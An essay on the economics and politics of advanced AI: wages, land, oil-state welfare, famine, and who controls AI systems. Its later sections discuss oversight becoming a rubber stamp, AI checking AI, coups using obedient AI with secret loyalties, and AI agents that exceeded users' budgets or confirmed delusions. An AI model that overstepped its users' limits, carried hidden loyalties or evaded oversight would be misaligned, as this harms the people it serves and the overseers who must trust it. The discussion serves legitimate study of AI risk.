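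| A phone | AI helps to design and build it | Data centres need memory chips too | New chip factories, after some years |
| Electricity | AI helps to design and run power stations | Data centres use a lot of power | New power stations and lines, after some years |
| Food | Robots do the farm work | Machines compete for land and energy | Higher yields from the same land |
| A home | Robots do the building | Machines compete for land | Taller buildings, but no more land |

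A shortage of memory chips would be a nuisance, but people can delay replacing a phone in a way they can't delay eating. If data centres made chips, electricity and land all dearer, the rise in land prices would probably be the hardest to reverse.

A new data centre can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. Suppose a local grid costs $100 million a year and delivers a billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for the grid. A data centre then uses another 250 million kilowatt-hours. If the existing lines can carry the extra power, the same cost is spread over more electricity and the charge falls to 8 cents. If the data centre needs new lines that cost $50 million a year, and all customers share that cost, the charge rises to 12 cents. The grid may also have to buy power from more expensive power stations. Gas prices and repairs to old lines can raise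 bills too, so researchers need to compare similar places with and without data centres to find out how much a data centre has added to household bills.

Noah Smith remarked in 2024 that energy prices had hardly changed. Companies have built many more data centres since then, so his remark is poor evidence about bills in 2026.

The household described at the start has $2,500 a month and needs $2,000 for necessities. Suppose that $2,000 consists of $1,000 for rent, $700 for food, $100 for electricity and $200 for other things. If the price of electricity rises 50%, the total becomes $2,050. If rent rises 50%, the total becomes $2,500.

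If the household's $1,500 wage comes from an office job and falls by 11.5%, as in the extreme scenario, its total income drops to about $2,330. That still covers necessities at the old prices, and even with more expensive electricity, but it falls $170 short if rent has risen by half. Cheap legal advice and free software wouldn't make up the difference. The scenario leaves a single worker on $100 a day well above subsistence, but a household with little to spare could fall below it if land became scarce at the same time.

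### What would show that the pessimists are right

Barnett's forecast requires pay to fall in almost every occupation, including the fitter's, until it no longer covers necessities. Lower pay for office workers would not be enough to confirm it, because that also happens in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. In that scenario, pay falls in cognitive jobs but rises everywhere else, and people who lose office work can eventually move into other jobs.

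The most direct measure is how long someone on low pay has to work to afford a day's food, rent and heating. If a fitter earns $100 in eight hours and needs $30 a day for these necessities, she has to work 2.4 hours. If her pay halved and their price doubled, she would have to work 9.6 hours, so an eight-hour day would no longer cover them. Economists would need to calculate this separately for each occupation and region, because an average could hide many people who were already going hungry.

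Another sign would be pay that follows the price of AI. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy in which AI can replace some workers, such as translators, while others, such as machine learning engineers, are needed to build it. The price of AI caps a translator's pay, as it did the bookkeeper's. But AI also needs engineers, whose pay rises as it gets more productive. While firms still use both AI and translators, the equations imply

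engineer's pay / translator's pay = (c × A)^(1/s)

where A is the productivity of making AI, s is the engineers' share of the cost of making it, and c is a constant that depends on s. If s is 0.5, doubling A makes the ratio four times as large. The number of translators and engineers makes no difference to the ratio. The pay of workers whom AI neither replaces nor needs, such as nurses, grows in line with GDP.

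Jackson and Kanik don't test this theory on wage data, but it suggests a useful comparison between the price of AI and the pay of people who do the same work. If the price of AI translation halves and translators' pay halves too, customers probably regard the two as equivalent, but if translators' pay hardly moves, they still don't. The theory also gives another reason not to conclude too much from stable wages, because AI has no effect on pay until it is productive enough to be worth making, and pay can start to fall soon after that.

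The return on capital would help show whether a fall in wages was temporary or lasting. If wages fell while machines earned unusually high returns, people would have reason to build more machines, and wages could recover as long as some work still needed people. A continued fall in wages after returns were back to normal, while land rents kept rising, would look much more like Barnett's long-run forecast.

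## Do governments support people whose work they do not need?

If the kitchen fitter's wage fell below the price of her groceries, she would depend on a government that gained nothing from her work. Governments have been in a similar position before. Some get most of their money from oil, which takes very few workers to produce, and most support old and disabled people who will never work again. People whose work their government did not need have generally done well where their votes counted or their rulers feared them, and often badly elsewhere.

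### What oil does to democracy

Drago and Laine based their idea of an intelligence curse on oil states, so their argument is stronger if oil does make governments answer less to their people. Ross (2001) ran an early statistical test of this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*. He used democracy scores from 0 to 10 for 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 to check whether countries that depended more on oil exports had lower scores five years later. He controlled for income, religion, earlier democracy scores and OECD membership.

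A country as dependent on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria, where oil exports equalled about 45% of GDP, scored about 1.5 points lower because of it. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. Ross points out that farming employs more people and brings the state less money directly. This suggests that the harm comes from revenue that takes few workers to produce, as AI revenue would.

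Ross considers several explanations. Oil money lets a ruler keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in government. It also pays for patronage and police. Growth based on oil may also fail to bring the education and skilled jobs that help people organise.

But Kuwait might have been undemocratic even without oil. One way to address this is to compare each country with its own past. Ross did this and mentions in a footnote that oil had no statistically significant effect. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo focused on this comparison in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using histories going back as far as 1800. They found no sign that countries became less democratic as their resource income grew. They judged that 45 of the 53 states that relied on resources had benefited or been unaffected.

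In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that each side was partly right. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments seized the industry, and the money went to rulers. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it, and five times as often when only the larger producers were counted as oil countries. Andersen and Ross also object that Haber and Menaldo observed that oil states became more democratic over time but did not check how much faster other states were changing.

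Governments also seem to become more democratic when oil production declines. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose production fell for at least ten years after a peak. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores had risen by an average of nine points out of 100, relative to the trend among the 36. State revenue fell, protests became more common and elections became more competitive. An AI industry has no comparable reason to decline, so people could not count on the same thing happening.

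Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see no consensus among researchers that oil harms democracy, but substantial evidence that it stabilises authoritarian rule. Oil appears to do less harm in countries that are already democratic. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared each of 12 oil countries with a weighted average of similar countries that had no oil shock. After oil discoveries peaked, democracy scores were on average 8% lower than in the comparison group, but India and Colombia, which were already fairly democratic, showed no significant change. Two countries are a small sample, but the University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* reports a similar pattern among 1,255 leaders between 1950 and 2010: giant oil finds made leaders less likely to lose office only where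 democracy was weak.

This is fairly good news for the fitter if she lives in an old democracy. But nearly all these countries still needed their people as teachers, police officers and soldiers. The studies show what happens when a government gets money without much labour, a milder change than an economy that needs no labour at all.

### Why some oil states are generous

Some rulers who deny people a vote still build them hospitals. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where a small circle around the president controls the money, it fell only from 263 to 109.

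Oman's government used to spend little on its people. In 1968, Sultan Said budgeted 75% for defence and about 2% for health and education together. He thought schools bred rebellion, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." Rebels in the south then set out to overthrow the whole government, and another group began organising in the cities. In July 1970, the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British support. The country went from 3 schools to 68 in three years, and from 13 clinics to 29. British diplomats reported that the new services were winning rebels over.

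Eibl and Hertog conclude that rulers with oil money spend it on the population when an organised movement threatens to take over the central government. They don't expect separatists to have this effect, since public services will not satisfy people who want their own country. Rulers without oil may be just as frightened, but they find it harder to pay for both soldiers and schools. In a worldwide comparison, oil states that faced such a threat had secondary school enrolment about 15 percentage points higher over the following 15 years than oil states that didn't. The results for primary schools were mixed. British advisers may also have mattered in Oman, but Eibl and Hertog find the same pattern in other Gulf monarchies.

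The Gulf states are the best evidence that a government can support people for decades without needing their work. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up most of the population and do most of the work, but citizens get most of the benefits. If rulers looked after people only for their labour, most of the benefits would go to foreigners.

*The Intelligence Curse* objects that a government that pays people out of fear can go back to repression, and that AI could help it detect a revolt early and defeat it with drones. Eibl and Hertog argue that welfare tends to last once it exists, because cutting it gives the opposition a cause. But this deters cuts only while the opposition is dangerous. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) also presents a model in which giving people a large share of the oil money can prevent violence, but giving them a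 small share can trigger it.

Norway shares its oil wealth for reasons that long predate the oil. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden points out that the country had been a stable democracy since 1905, with working courts, an active press and little corruption. Its fund is now worth over $300,000 per person. Norway shows that a good democracy can manage such wealth for its people. But Norwegians have kept working and paying taxes, so their example doesn't show what would happen if votes were their only influence over the government.

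### Alaska's dividend and Iran's cash

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. The formula in the law takes 21% of the fund's income over five years, sets aside half of that for dividends, and divides it equally among eligible residents. In 2016, this came to $1.362 billion, or about $2,000 each. Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of it, and residents received $1,022 each. He said the cut was needed to ensure future dividends, according to the Associated Press (2017).

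A state senator and two former legislators sued. They argued that the constitutional amendment voters approved in 1976 to create the fund allowed the dividend to be paid automatically. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The constitution protects the money in the fund, but the legislature has to approve the dividend every year and the governor can veto it.

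Since then, Alaskans have usually received much less than the formula would give them.

| Year | Dividend under the formula | Payment | Share of the formula amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About $2,000 | $1,022 | 51% |
| 2023 | About $3,900 | $1,312 | 34% |
| 2026 | About $3,900 | $1,200 | 31% |

The last formula amount is an estimate from *PFD cuts leave money on the table* by Keithley (2026), who campaigns against the cuts. The 2026 payment also includes $200 of energy relief, which the state could afford because the Iran war had raised oil prices. Sabbatini reports that the basic $1,000 is the same as in 2025, when it was the lowest dividend ever after inflation.

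The dividend competes with schools and health care for money from the fund, which now pays for 50–60% of state operations. Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports that since 2020 legislators have approved larger dividends in election years. Pressure from voters evidently raises the dividend, but it has not secured the full amount.

The fitter could not live on any of these payments. Even $3,900 a year is less than $11 a day, and she needs $30. If the state paid out 5% of the $83 billion fund every year and spent nothing on services, each recipient would get about $17 a day.

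Alaska's record gives reason for both optimism and pessimism. The dividend has lasted over four decades and the fund still exists, but politicians cut the payment by two-thirds without repealing the formula for calculating it. Most Alaskans have other income, and the state has no income tax, so many may prefer a smaller dividend to a new tax. A cut that large could starve people who lived entirely on the payment, though they would also fight harder to protect it.

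Iran's government let inflation erode its payments. In December 2010, it sharply raised the subsidised prices of fuel and bread and began paying nearly everyone 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45. Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei (2018), in *Cash transfers and labor supply*, put this at about 28% of the median income per person and found no evidence that the payments made people work less. But the government left the amount unchanged while prices roughly tripled over the next seven years, so the payment then bought about a third as much as at the start. Alaska's formula and a rule that raised Iran's payment with prices would have helped only if governments had followed them.

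### Why rulers gave people the vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that European elites shared power because they feared revolution. The elites could have offered the poor money instead, but the poor had no reason to believe the payments would continue once the danger passed.

Suppose workers can threaten a revolt in only two of the next twenty years. If the rich pay them 10 units in each of those years and nothing in the others, the workers get 20. If a revolt would bring them 50, they revolt. But if they can vote, and use their votes to take 3 units from the rich every year, they get 60 without fighting. The rich prefer this to losing everything, so they give workers the vote. If workers could threaten a revolt in fifteen of the twenty years, the rich could buy them off without giving them the vote, because the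 threat would force them to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, with its strong socialist movement, got a welfare state before it got full democracy, and the same logic fits Oman.

Some good evidence supports their theory. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's 1832 reform, said he wanted to prevent the need for revolution. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen, 2014) found that European countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in other countries. But fear was probably not the only cause. *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico, 2004) argues that much of Britain's elite wanted a wider electorate because it would make politicians spend less on favours and more on public goods such as clean water.

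If machines did the policing, a revolt might bring workers nothing, and the rich would no longer need to offer them money or votes. But the theory is about why elites grant the vote, and the fitter already has it. Somebody would have to take it away or make it meaningless, and voters could try to stop them while people still controlled the machines. This gives citizens of existing democracies an advantage over people who do not yet have the vote.

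#### Armies and taxes on the rich

Mass military service may have done more than the vote to raise taxes on the rich. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage study 20 countries over two centuries and find that these taxes rose most where governments raised mass armies, and that extending the vote had little effect on its own. The top US income tax rate went from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918. Countries that stayed out of the First World War raised their rates much less.

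Scheve and Stasavage explain this by fairness. If the state made poor men risk their lives while the rich stayed at home and profited from the war, people thought the rich should pay more tax. If robots did the fighting, there would be no soldiers to compensate. Scheve and Stasavage think the argument has already lost much of its force, because modern weapons have made mass armies less useful.

Governments kept supporting people after they stopped drafting them. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and many European countries followed, but OECD countries still spend about a fifth of national income on social programs, more than in 1980. Mass armies may therefore explain why taxes on the rich rose so high, but not why retired people get pensions.

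### Pensioners and disabled people

Rich countries pay for eighty-year-olds' hip operations, which a government looking only for a financial return would not do. Several explanations are plausible, but none covers every case.

| Possible reason | Evidence for it | What it doesn't explain | If nobody earned a wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Older people vote in large numbers | Dictatorships pay pensions too | Almost everyone would vote for support, if elections still decided anything |
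| Family ties | Workers don't want their parents to go hungry | States also support people without relatives | Few people would have a relative who owned much |
| Past contributions | Many pensions depend on years of work | People disabled from birth get support too | The fitter could claim this, but her grandchildren could not |
| Expected future need | Every worker expects to grow old | People support some groups they will never join | Large owners might never expect to need the payments |

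Pensions do not seem to depend heavily on votes. In *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (2004), Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found that democracies and dictatorships with similar incomes and populations spent similar shares of output on pensions and other social programmes. This is encouraging for people who might lose political power, but those dictatorships still needed workers, and promising workers a pension can help keep them loyal.

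Past contributions give people a moral claim to support, but their legal claim is often weaker than they expect. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court ruled that paying Social Security taxes doesn't give a worker a property right to the benefits. Congress can change them, much as Alaska's legislature can change the dividend, but it has rarely been willing to cut them for people who have already retired.

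Public opinion also depends on whether people seem responsible for their situation. Wim van Oorschot (2006), in *Making the Difference in Social Europe*, used surveys from 23 European countries and found that people were most willing to support the elderly, then sick and disabled people, then the unemployed, and finally immigrants. If there were no jobs, nobody could blame the fitter for being unemployed, so voters might come to see her more as they see a pensioner. Immigrants' low ranking is a bad sign for people in countries without an AI industry, who would need foreigners to pay for them.

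The worst precedent is Nazi Germany, where the government murdered disabled people whom it considered a burden. Its propaganda stressed what their care cost other Germans. In the first phase, it killed about 70,000 people in gas chambers in 1940 and 1941. Hitler halted that phase after relatives and clergy protested, but doctors and nurses went on killing patients with drugs and starvation. Family ties gave the victims some protection even in a dictatorship, but far too little to save most of them.

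The largest difference from today is who would pay. Pensioners live on the output of workers who expect to be pensioners themselves. In a fully automated economy, most people would depend on the few who owned the machines, or on a state that taxed the machines. Almost everyone would then have a selfish reason to vote for generous payments, a larger majority than pensioners have ever had. But the owners would have less reason than today's workers to agree to the payments.

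### The Bengal famine

People can starve even when there is enough food. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argues that this happened in Bengal in 1943, when, by his estimate, about three million people died. In his account, whether a person starves depends on her "entitlement", the food she can get with what she owns, earns or receives. A farmer can eat her own rice, but a labourer has to buy it.

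Sen calculated that Bengal's food supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. But the price of rice almost tripled between December 1942 and August 1943, as wartime spending, hoarding and official trade restrictions pushed it up. A labourer whose wage stayed the same could then buy little more than a third as much rice as before. Fishermen, craftsmen and barbers also lost customers, because people who were short of food stopped buying anything else. Sharecroppers, who received part of the crop, did better than labourers on cash wages.

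During the Bengal famine of 1943, the government had the means to feed people, and it gave priority to those it considered useful. The government and employers supplied cheap food to industrial workers in Calcutta, whose work the war effort needed, while people in the countryside starved. Many of the starving walked to the city and died on its streets.

Critics doubt Sen's harvest figures, which came from unreliable official estimates. Peter Bowbrick (1986), in *The Causes of Famine*, argues that the shortage was much larger than Sen thought. Mark Tauger (2003) points to a fungus that badly damaged the rice crop in late 1942. If they are right, Bengal is a poor example of famine amid normal supplies, and the authorities needed to bring in food as well as help people buy it. But a shortage does not explain why labourers died while Calcutta's industrial workers ate, so Sen's point about purchasing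 power holds even if his figures are wrong.

An automated economy could repeat this on a larger scale if the owners of data centres outbid other people for land and energy. The kitchen fitter would be in the labourer's position, with a fixed payment instead of a fixed wage. Payments that rose with food prices would protect her better, as would a direct right to food, which is roughly what the sharecroppers had.

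Sen also observed that famines don't happen in working democracies with a free press, because governments that have to face voters act in time. Bengal was under colonial rule, and India has had no famine on that scale since independence. When drought destroyed harvests in Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the state government gave almost five million people temporary jobs on public works so that they could afford food. This is some of the best evidence that votes can keep people alive when their usual work disappears. But the drought ended and the workers went back to their farms. If people lost their wages for good, their government would have to pay them for the rest of their lives.

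## If every AI system obeys its operator, are people safe?

Public works fed people in Maharashtra because officials obeyed ministers, and ministers had to win elections. AI that reliably obeys its operator would replace only the officials. It would not make operators answerable to anyone else, so people could go hungry even if every AI system did exactly what its operator told it to do.

### Three kinds of control

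People often use "control" to mean three different things, and a country can have one without the others. The first is an operator's ability to direct and correct his own AI system. The second is the public's ability to change how all the systems together affect it, for example by passing a law. The third is that control of the systems everyone depends on is spread widely enough that no small group can use them to dominate the rest.

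Suppose ten banks each wrongly reject 20% of sound loan applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all ten reject a given sound applicant is about one in ten million. The banks then switch to the same AI system, which wrongly rejects only 10%. Every bank now makes better decisions, and the system does what each bank wants. But it makes the same mistakes at every bank, so one sound applicant in ten can't get a loan from any of them.

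*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) calls this danger "algorithmic monoculture". The paper doesn't consider it inevitable, because people may use different models, or the same model in different ways. Parliament could also make the banks hear appeals. But if the banks could ignore parliament, the public would have lost control even though no machine had disobeyed. If the company that supplied the system could also quietly block loans to its critics, a few people would have gained control over everyone else.

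| | Each system obeys its operator | The public can steer the combined result | No small group controls the systems that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many suppliers, and a parliament that can enforce its laws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One supplier, which parliament can still overrule | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thousands of competing firms that no government can regulate | Yes | No | Yes |
| A president whose robot police obey only him | Yes | No | No |

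None of these cases needs an AI system with goals of its own.

### Losing control of systems that obey

An official who signs 400 benefit decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. She can reject any of them but hardly has time to find out which ones she should. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno call this a rubber stamp. They argue that a person supervises a system only if she has the time, information and incentive to contest its output, and actually thinks about it.

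The same problem is much larger at the scale Christiano considered. He imagined 7 billion people managing the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, or a thousand each. If everyone spent eight hours a day on it, each AI worker would get about 29 seconds of attention a day. With 70 trillion workers, each would get about three seconds. He expected the AI systems that people left alone to outnumber and outperform those they managed closely.

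The numbers alone don't prove that people would lose control. The head of a large company can't watch every employee either. She sets goals, reads reports and has somebody look into anything odd. But she relies on thousands of people who understand parts of the work and can tell her when a report is wrong. If AI systems did the work and also wrote the reports, she would have far fewer ways to find out about errors.

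Competition discourages people from slowing down to check AI's decisions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how dependence on AI could grow until reversing it would do too much harm. Managers who refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind rivals who accept it, and as AI speeds up the work, only more AI can keep pace. AI first writes emails, then runs departments, and eventually manages supply chains too complex for any person. People lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching the systems off would cut off their livelihoods, just as shutting down the power grid would today. Armies face the same pressure, because one without AI would lose to one that had it. Each step looks sensible to the person who takes it, so people can lose control without anyone deciding to give it up.

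This is a forecast, and Hendrycks and colleagues offer no data on firms that have gone through it. Their comparison with power grids also suggests how people could depend on AI and still control it. No rich country could shut off its electricity, but governments still regulate the companies that supply it and can replace the people who run them. This works because plenty of engineers understand the grid. Dependence on AI would be far more dangerous if nobody could check the systems or replace them.

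### Why checking becomes scarce

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that, as AI gets cheaper, the scarce thing will be people's capacity to check what it has done. In its model, the cost of checking a task is

w × t / S

where w is an expert's wage, t is how long it takes to learn whether the work was good, and S is the expert's experience. Suppose w is $100 an hour and S is 1. A task that shows its quality in half an hour costs $50 to check, and one that takes 20 hours costs $2,000. If AI becomes a thousand times cheaper, both costs stay the same.

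Some work is much easier to check than to do. A mathematician can verify a proof without knowing how the AI found it. Business strategy is very hard to check, because years may pass before anyone knows whether a plan was good, and an AI system can produce excellent quarterly figures in the meantime. The paper predicts the most trouble from work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

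It measures the resulting loss as

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

where L is the amount of AI work, s is the share that people check, and τ is how closely the AI's work matches what people intended. If experts check 500 of 1,000 units and τ is 0.9, 50 units go wrong unnoticed. If AI work grows to 10,000 units and the experts can still check only 500, the loss is 950. There is ten times as much AI work and 19 times as much undetected bad work.

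The number of people who can check AI's work may even shrink. Beginners become experts partly by doing the routine work that AI now takes over. Experts who correct an AI system's mistakes also produce data that can train it to replace them. Firms already seem to be hiring fewer beginners in occupations exposed to AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) finds that students using generative AI spent less time on maths problems and retained less knowledge, effects that earlier tools such as calculators had not had. Both results suggest that the next generation could be unable to supervise AI, but neither shows that it will be.

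#### AI that checks AI

A firm that runs short of experts can have one AI system check another. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. A checker with unrelated weaknesses might catch 90, but one that learned from the same data might share the blind spots that caused the mistakes and catch only 40. Either way, the firm can truthfully say that it checked all 1,000 decisions, so its customers may trust it equally in both cases.

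This is a good reason not to count AI checks as equal to human ones. Epoch AI's finding that models preferred their own output to better work by people strengthens it. But *Some Simple Economics of AGI* assumes that the errors overlap heavily, without measuring the overlap. If models from rival companies made different mistakes, they could check each other fairly well, especially if people also tested a random sample.

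#### Who pays for mistakes

Even a firm with enough experts may not use them to check decisions. Suppose checking a decision costs $50, and one unchecked decision in a hundred does $10,000 of harm, so an unchecked decision does $100 of harm on average. If the firm has to pay for only a fifth of the harm, checking saves it at most $20 a decision. It won't check, and a competitor that does will have higher costs. If the law makes the firm pay for all the harm, checking becomes worthwhile.

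The paper therefore recommends strict liability, compulsory insurance and records that let investigators trace what an AI system did. These measures would work best where the harm is easy to trace and the firm is rich enough to pay, and would do less about damage that appears ten years later. They might also concentrate power. The paper predicts that the best experts will gather in the few companies large enough to insure AI's work.

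### How often people accept AI advice

People often accept AI advice without examining it, even when they have the time and ability to. To test this, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave people logic puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong (*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, 2026). Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly, always confidently.

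Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, describes a first experiment with 359 participants in a laboratory and 81 online. People without a chatbot got about 46% of the puzzles right. People with one got 71% right when it was correct and about 31% when it was wrong. Those who opened the chat followed its wrong advice about 80% of the time. Having the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it misled them. Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds* reports that across all three experiments, with 1,372 participants, people accepted faulty answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time.

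Money and feedback helped people reject faulty advice in an experiment with 450 participants. Half earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the faulty advice, compared with 20% for the others. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) finds that this suppression persists even when people have an incentive to be accurate.

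Shaw and Nave chose puzzles that trick people, and little depended on the answers. A doctor or a judge might take more care. But a judge rarely learns within seconds whether she was right, so she would lack the feedback that helped the participants catch mistakes.

#### Real conversations

Outside the lab, people seldom leave a judgment entirely to AI, though they do so more often in personal matters. *Who's in Charge?* covers 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. AI classifiers screened them for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, or in which users left moral judgments or important personal decisions to the AI.

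The most common severe problem, found in 0.076% of conversations, was that the conversation could distort the user's view of reality, for example because the AI confirmed a delusion. Severe cases of users handing over moral judgments or actions to the AI were rarer. But at least moderate problems appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a partner and appeared to send the AI's words unchanged. A few later regretted it, typically saying things like "it wasn't me".

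A rate of 0.076% would still mean 76,000 conversations a day for a service that handles 100 million a day. Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe problems more favorably than average, so a company that trained its AI to earn good ratings might encourage them. Such conversations seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the cause is unclear, and the mix of people who left ratings may have changed.

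These figures are rough. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they usually couldn't tell what a user valued or did next. In a test, over 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a person's, but the scale had only four levels, so the AI could rate a "mild" case as "moderate" and still be within one level. The study also provides little evidence about delegation by managers and officials. A ministry that accepts a bad recommendation from an AI can harm millions of people who never consulted one, while a bad love letter from a chatbot mostly harms the user.

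### When AI agents bargain for people

An AI agent can follow its instructions faithfully and still lose to a better agent. *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested this with real goods in December 2025. Sixty-nine employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, received $100 each, and left the haggling to AI agents. In the market whose deals counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

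The researchers also ran three other versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, differences of roughly 12–13% of the average price of about $20. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect, so people couldn't make up for a weak model with that instruction, at least.

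The people with Haiku, the weaker model, hardly noticed the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, while people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and a company trying to get the most out of strangers might exploit a weak agent much more.

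*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found smaller losses for buyers in simulated negotiations between nine models over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. When weaker models faced DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest, they paid 1–2% more as buyers and received 7–14% less as sellers than DeepSeek-R1 did against itself. Some models also disobeyed their users. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases. The models are now old, and another AI model estimated the sellers' costs, so the exact percentages matter less than the gap between strong and weak agents.

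If the kitchen fitter's agent negotiated a rent of $1,000 a month with her landlord's better agent, a 2% disadvantage would cost her $20 a month and a 12% disadvantage would cost her $120. These figures are illustrative, because neither experiment involved rents. For someone who lives on $30 a day, $120 covers four days' food and rent. She could lose this money even if her agent were perfectly loyal to her, and she might never find out how much she had lost.

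### Seizing power with obedient AI

In August 1991, hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted to storm the Russian parliament building. Commanders of elite units refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days. Robots that always obeyed their operator would have attacked. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that human misuse of AI may begin with a system that works exactly as intended.

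*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) describes three ways AI could help a small group take over. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. A developer could build a secret loyalty into systems the government later buys. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack better than their opponents.

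A country could also use AI to dominate other countries. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with the only superintelligence could dictate terms to the rest, and that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian government "unshakable". They argue that states can prevent a monopoly on superintelligence by threatening to use cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres to sabotage any project that comes close to achieving one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

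| Danger | Proposed safeguard | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Police and soldiers that obey one leader | AI systems that refuse to help with a coup | The leader may change the law or remove the restriction |
| A secret loyalty | Independent audits of how developers train their AI | Auditors may not find it |
| A few people with the only powerful AI | Access for parliaments, courts and rival parties too | More people could misuse it or let it leak |
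| One state that dominates the others | Threats of sabotage by rival states | A mistaken attack could start a war |

The threat of sabotage might protect one state from another, but it would do little for citizens whose own government used its machines against them. For them, the most useful safeguard is AI that refuses to help with a coup. That requires an exception to the operator's control, since a robot ordered to fire on parliament would have to disobey. AI that acts on its own view of what is lawful would be dangerous too. A reasonable compromise is a narrow, public list of things that police and military systems must refuse to do. The exception would allow them only to refuse, so they would stay out of the fight and not choose a government themselves.

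### Could good advisers increase people's control?

AI advice can give people more control over their lives, especially if they would otherwise get no advice. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that it can improve poor decisions and help people who can't afford a professional. They also stress that researchers don't yet know how many people delegate important decisions to AI, because most studies rely on surveys about use or willingness instead of observing what people do.

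Shaw and Nave's results are less gloomy than the term "cognitive surrender" suggests. Their chatbot was wrong roughly half the time. If it was wrong exactly half the time, people with access to it averaged about 51% accuracy in the first experiment, compared with 46% for people without it. On those figures, a chatbot that is right more than about 38% of the time would raise average accuracy. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) accepts that deferring to AI may be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people. Shaw advises people who want to keep their skills to form their own answer first and then let the AI challenge it.

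The negotiation experiments also compared weak agents only with strong ones, not with having no agent. Many of Anthropic's volunteers were glad to get rid of things they might never have sold themselves, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. A tenant who is bad at haggling might do better with a mediocre agent than alone.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a hopeful future in which people's ability to check AI grows along with AI itself. Better tools would summarise what AI systems had done, and new experts would train in simulations instead of on the job. Expert medical care, teaching and public administration could become cheap enough for everyone. Voters could have an adviser read the whole national budget and tell them who gained from it, which almost none can do now.

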